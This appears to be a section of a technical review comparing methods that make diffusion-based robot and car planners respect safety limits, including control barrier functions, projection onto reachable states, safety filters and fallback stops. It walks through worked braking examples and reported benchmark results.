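*Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (Balim, Li and Du, 2026) shows the same problem with a simulated pendulum, which the controller had to balance upright without exceeding a speed limit. The paper compares an ordinary diffusion planner with two other methods. The first, from *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), forces every planned state to meet the limit. The second, the paper's own Model Predictive Diffuser (MPDiffuser), also corrects plans to fit the pendulum's physics. The table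 shows success rates when each method sampled several plans and executed the highest-ranked one.

| Plans sampled | 1 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 62% | 91% | 66% |
| SafeDiffuser | 49% | 47% | 45% |
| MPDiffuser | 69% | 93% | 91% |

SafeDiffuser did worse than the planner with no safety constraint. Balim and colleagues attribute this to plans that the pendulum couldn't follow. The ordinary planner improved with 8 samples but got worse with 64, because a larger set is more likely to contain a plan that is predicted to perform very well but is impossible to follow.

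### Making plans the robot can follow

#### Projection onto reachable states

*DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each planned state with a nearby one that the robot can reach. From state $s_t$, the reachable next states are

$$R(s_t) = \{\, f(s_t, a) : a \in \mathcal A \,\}$$

where $f$ is a simulator and $\mathcal A$ is the set of possible actions. The program starts from the robot's real state, simulates the most extreme actions, and treats the region between the resulting states as reachable. It moves the next planned state to the closest point in that region, then repeats the process from there.

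Each correction starts from the previous one, so the projection can compound errors too. With a simulated hopping robot, choosing the closest reachable state at every step produced a plan that drifted increasingly far from the original, even though a feasible recorded trajectory was nearby. A version that also uses the planned actions was more reliable across robots. It simulates each planned action, and a small network adjusts the action to bring the simulated state closer to the planned one.

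In open-loop simulation, this version raised the survival rate from 50% to 72% for the hopping robot, from 58% to 86% for a walking robot and from 65% to 87% for a quadcopter. When Bouvier and colleagues projected from the first denoising step, none of the quadcopter's plans got through a slalom course, compared with about 80% when they projected only in the later steps or after the last one. Early arrays are almost pure noise, so the nearest feasible trajectory has little to do with the task. Projecting during training as well made no clear difference, which suggests a builder can add projection to an existing model.

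A real four-legged robot also had to walk 3 m along a corridor 1 m wide without replanning. It succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with DDAT and 10 of 30 with the ordinary model. Each model's 30 trials reused only three sampled plans, so the difference may depend on which plans the models happened to produce. In simulation, both models had kept this robot upright every time.

DDAT checks only whether the robot can make each movement. Its projection can push a plan into an obstacle that the original plan avoided, so the obstacle check has to come after the projection.

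#### Alternating a planner with a dynamics model

MPDiffuser doesn't need a simulator, because it learns the dynamics from recordings with a second diffusion model. Each denoising step has two parts. The dynamics model first adjusts the planned states to fit the current actions, and the planner then adjusts states and actions together to suit the task. This approximates sampling plans with probability proportional to

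$$p_{\text{plan}}(\tau)\; p_{\text{dyn}}(\tau)^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ here sets the weight of the dynamics. A ranking program then estimates the reward and the safety cost of each plan, and picks the highest reward within the cost budget.

Alternating doubles the computation, to about 0.58 seconds per action, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. On three datasets of simulated walking and running, the planner averaged 69.3 with 100 denoising steps and 68.8 with 200, while MPDiffuser averaged 74.4 with 100 alternating steps.

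On seven simulated tasks with a safety budget, MPDiffuser's average safety cost was between 27% and 94% of the budget. Staying within the budget sometimes meant a lower reward. In one driving task, MPDiffuser earned a normalised reward of 0.50, compared with 0.72 for plain imitation, whose safety cost was more than four times the budget. Individual runs can exceed the budget even when the average does not, so limiting the average is weaker than limiting every run.

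### Control barrier functions

A hard limit needs a rule for each action. A control barrier function $h$ is a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If the state changes as $\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a$, where $f$ is now the motion without any control, an action $a$ is permitted when

$$\nabla h(s)^\top\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big) \;\ge\; -\kappa\, h(s)$$

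The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, provided it always has a permitted action. A safety filter normally executes the permitted action closest to the planned one.

For a vehicle approaching a wall, let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed, $a$ the acceleration and $b$ the hardest possible braking. A suitable barrier function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

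$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{v\,a}{b}$$

With $v = 20$ m/s, $b = 8$ m/s² and $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, the filter gives these limits:

| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | hold speed or brake |
| 60 m | 35 m | brake at 1 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 15 m | brake at 5 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 m | brake at the full 8 m/s² |

$h$ stays constant under full braking, so a permitted action exists whenever $h$ is at least zero. If the designer had used $h = d$ and treated speed as the control, the rule would have been $v \le \kappa d$, which would allow 20 m/s at 40 m. To keep following that rule from there, the car would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than it can manage.

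### Where to apply the limit

#### At every denoising step

SafeDiffuser applies the barrier condition to the denoising process. It treats the change in each planned state from one denoising step to the next as a control, $u_t^i$, and requires

$$\nabla h(s_t^i)^\top u_t^i + \kappa\, h(s_t^i) \ge 0$$

for every planned time step $t$ and every denoising step $i$. An optimiser finds the smallest change to the ordinary denoising step that satisfies this. Planned states that start outside the safe set, as random noise often does, then move towards its boundary.

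In maze tests, the plans met the limits to within a millionth on the scale of $h$. Planned states that start outside the limits tend to end up right on the boundary, which leaves no margin for drift. The task score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81, though scores varied widely between runs. States can also get stuck if noise puts them on the wrong side of an obstacle, because the condition prevents them from crossing to the right side later. Xiao and colleagues offer two variants that avoid this by relaxing the limit in the early denoising steps.

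Ku and Lyu (2026) object in *PC-Diffuser* that SafeDiffuser keeps the plan safe across denoising steps but not across the time steps of the drive. SafeDiffuser's theorem partly addresses this objection, because its condition covers every planned time step as well as every denoising step. When the theorem applies, the whole finished plan is within the limits.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the executed trajectory is safe. It doesn't require the robot to be able to move from one planned state to the next, and it doesn't limit how far the robot can drift from the plan. It also doesn't cover the motion between planned states, so a plan could pass through a thin wall. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between planning and control, and suggest that a lower-level controller with its own barrier function could keep the motion between planned states safe.

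#### On the predicted clean plan

A noisy array isn't a plan that anyone will execute, so it doesn't need to avoid obstacles. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, therefore constrain only the clean plan that the network expects to reach:

1. Run an ordinary denoising step.
2. Estimate the clean plan from the result.
3. Find the closest plan that meets the limits, taking any other costs into account.
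4. Shift the noisy array by the difference between the two plans, scaled to the current noise level.

The last denoising step returns the corrected clean plan itself. This plan meets the limits if the optimiser finds a feasible solution to its last problem.

Giaretta and colleagues measured safety in the executed runs. The first two tests used two versions of a simulated maze with obstacles that weren't in the training data, and a simple controller steered a ball along a single plan. In the third, a simulated arm had to pass between pillars, replanning after every four actions. The table gives the share of 100 runs without a safety violation.

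| Method | Maze, broad obstacles | Maze, narrow obstacles | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Penalty for violations, as guidance | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| Projection of the noisy plan | 22% | 78% | 77% |
| SafeDiffuser | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| DiRecT | 97% | 94% | 100% |

DiRecT achieved safety with little loss in task performance. It scored 1.50 in the broad maze and 1.62 in the narrow one, compared with 1.60 for Diffuser in both, and the arm reached its goal in every run. Planning was slow in the mazes, at 18 and 98 seconds per plan, but took only 0.7 seconds for the arm.

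Part of the success may come from a second constraint, which required the plan to obey a linear model of the dynamics fitted to the training data. SafeDiffuser and most of the other methods were adapted to use the same model, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but SafeDiffuser's scores come from a modified version. Even with this constraint, the ball hit an obstacle in 3 and 6 of the 100 maze runs.

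#### With a learned safety field

To apply any limit, a car must first predict where the obstacles will be. *BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to do this from the car's sensor data. For any position and future time, the network predicts how far that position lies inside another road user's space, with a value of zero outside obstacles.

At each denoising step, BridgeGuard fits a smooth curve to the predicted clean path and bends the curve in the direction that lowers the total value of this field. It does this by adjusting three coefficients of the curve, because moving each point separately would create kinks. The original driving planner needs no retraining.

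Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes that each contain one dangerous situation. With a planner called DiffusionDrive, the share of successful routes rose from 58.2% to 74.1% (about 35 more routes). With a stronger planner, BridgeDrive, it rose from 75.0% to 76.4% (three more routes), but the same settings averaged 75.2% in a separate test with repeated runs, so BridgeDrive's success rate did not clearly improve. Its driving score rose from 88.0 to about 91. Neither measure is a collision rate, so these results don't show how often the car broke a safety limit.

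BridgeGuard leaves the target speed unchanged and looks only 0.5 seconds ahead. At 20 m/s, a car covers 10 m in that time, but the car in the braking example needs 25 m to stop. The method can therefore steer around a nearby vehicle but can't replace a system that brakes in time. BridgeGuard's correction can also be weak where a path runs deep inside an obstacle, because the field is nearly flat there. Qiu and colleagues' proof of safety covers an idealised continuous process with an exact field, and they say it doesn't directly extend to the real system.

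#### Along the simulated motion

PC-Diffuser simulates how the car would follow the plan and applies the safety limit to the simulated motion. The limit uses a barrier function, defined as the gap between the two vehicles' outlines minus a safety margin. At each denoising step, a tracking controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow the predicted clean path. PC-Diffuser then moves a simple vehicle model along the path one time step at a time. It keeps the computed steering but reduces the speed wherever the barrier condition requires it. The resulting motion replaces the clean prediction, and denoising continues from there.

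Ku and Lyu tested it on 68 simulated city drives in which the original planner, Diffusion Planner, had always collided.

| Method | Collision rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Reward guidance away from obstacles | 74% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, three variants | 79–89% | 0.07–0.15 |
| Predictive controller with barrier constraints | 79% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10% | 0.59 |

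The percentages for the other safety methods fit a total of 70 drives better than 68, so the sets may have differed slightly, but that can't explain a gap this large. Testing only on drives in which the original planner crashed favours any changed planner, because new collisions in other drives aren't counted. But the score also rose on the full set of about 1,000 drives, from 0.83 to 0.88, and on a separate set of difficult drives, from 0.69 to 0.78.

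Replacing the vehicle model with a simpler rule that ignored the car's dynamics doubled the collision rate to 21%. Correcting only the finished plan resulted in a 17% collision rate. The full method takes five times as long as the original planner and produces two plans a second, so a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m between plans.

PC-Diffuser's results are stronger than its proof, which applies only to a car that can stop instantly among stationary obstacles. The proof says a permitted speed always exists because the car can choose a speed of zero. A real car can't do that at once, since stopping from 20 m/s within a tenth of a second would take 200 m/s² of braking. The formula for the change in $h$ also leaves out the other vehicle's movement. An oncoming car 15 m away and travelling at 10 m/s would arrive in 1.5 seconds even if PC-Diffuser's car were standing still.

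### How a safety filter can cause drift

When a filter overrides a planned action, it can move the robot into states that the training data doesn't cover. Suppose an arm is carrying a cup along a familiar path and a person reaches across. The filter pushes the arm 10 cm sideways, to a position that appears in no demonstration. The policy's next plan is likely to be worse, so the filter has to intervene again, and each intervention can take the arm further from the training data. Even if the arm avoids the person, it may drop the cup.

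Ku and Lyu describe a left turn across traffic. The predictive controller with barrier constraints, which could change both steering and speed, avoided the approaching cars by swerving into the oncoming lane. PC-Diffuser waited on its original path and then completed the turn.

The program sometimes had to break the barrier constraint because it couldn't find a speed that satisfied it. At the start of a drive, this happened 0.65 percentage points more often when PC-Diffuser corrected only the finished plan than it did at the first correction when PC-Diffuser corrected the plan repeatedly. Over whole drives, the difference grew to about 2.5 points. This fits the idea that correcting only the finished plan leads the car into situations that need more correction, although other differences between the two versions could contribute.

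#### Braking along the planned path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, apply the same principle to diffusion policies for robot arms. Their filter, PACS, turns the policy's actions into a continuous path and brakes along it when necessary. The arm still passes through the planned positions, only later, so it stays closer to situations the policy was trained on. In simulation and in three real tasks with people nearby, PACS improved task success by up to 68% over filters that react by changing the movement, including those that use control barrier functions.

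PACS decides when to brake using reachability analysis, which works out every position that the robot and the person could occupy while the robot stops. For example, an arm that moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts after 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² stops after 0.35 seconds and about 11 cm. A hand moving at up to 1.6 m/s could cover 56 cm in that time. If the hand might move straight towards the arm, PACS has to start braking while they are still 67 cm apart.

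Slowing down doesn't suit every task. A hopping robot can't pause in mid-air, and a cube on a conveyor belt keeps moving while the arm slows down. If an obstacle permanently blocks the path, the robot will stop safely but never finish, so a long stop should trigger a new plan. The program that tracks progress also has to slow the plan's clock when the robot slows, or it will count the delay as drift.

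### When no safe plan exists

Many planners return a plan even if none of their candidates is safe. When every plan exceeds the cost limit, MPDiffuser's ranking program picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. PC-Diffuser's solver can violate its own constraint, and so can the solver DiRecT uses to plan for several robots at once. This keeps the program running, but the robot may execute a plan that its planner has predicted to be unsafe. A separate check has to reject such plans and start a fallback manoeuvre.

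A solver can also miss a safe plan that exists. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) notes that a predictive controller may fail to find a safe solution if the diffusion model gives it a poor starting point. Its method guides denoising with barrier functions and uses the controller to refine the plan at every denoising step, which gives the controller better starting points. The paper reports better safety and task success than earlier methods in simulation with a robot arm, and it also includes tests on a real arm.

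To make sure that a fallback is available, the robot can prepare one before it needs it:

1. Check the next part of the plan together with a full stop at the end of it.
2. If both are safe, execute that part and store the stop.
3. If the next check fails or arrives late, execute the stored stop.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s executes 0.5 seconds of each plan, covering 10 m, and then needs 25 m to stop. At 40 m from a wall, the check passes because the car needs only 35 m. At 30 m, the next check fails, so the car carries out the stored stop and comes to rest 5 m from the wall. If the car had checked only the next 10 m of each plan, it would have driven on to 20 m from the wall, too close to stop.

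Stopping isn't always safe. Ku and Lyu point out that emergency braking can be dangerous in dense traffic, where a car behind may not react in time. A quadcopter has to hover or land, and an arm that freezes while pressing on someone's hand keeps hurting them. The fallback therefore has to end in a state where the robot can safely remain, and the builder has to test the manoeuvre at the speeds and positions where the robot will need it.

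### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee in these papers depends on a model of the robot. DDAT assumes a perfect simulator, and a learned model can become outdated. When Balim and colleagues weakened one ankle of a simulated walking robot, MPDiffuser's score fell from 77.6 to 58.6. Updating only the dynamics model with 100 new runs raised the score to 66.4. The dynamics model also has to suit the planner. MPDiffuser scored 70.3 when its planner was trained on skilled hopping and its dynamics model on less skilled hopping, and 109.9 when both were trained on the skilled data.

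The guarantees also depend on accurate information about where the obstacles are and how they might move. A barrier function can account for a child hidden behind a parked van only if the designer includes that possibility. Treating every hidden area as occupied would be safer, but the car would have to drive much more slowly.

The safety margin has to include tracking error, so that error needs a known upper limit. If the robot can be 10 cm from its plan and the sensors can misplace an obstacle by 15 cm, the planned clearance has to be at least 25 cm. The margin also has to cover the distance travelled between the filter's checks, which is 2 m for a car moving at 20 m/s with ten checks a second. If deviations keep growing, as they do when the growth factor is above 1, no fixed margin is enough for a long run.

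Finally, the robot has to start in a state from which a safe action exists. For the car in the braking example, a filter that switches on 24 m from the wall is too late. Limits can also conflict. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian while a lorry follows closely behind, it may be able to satisfy either limit alone but not both, so the designer has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.
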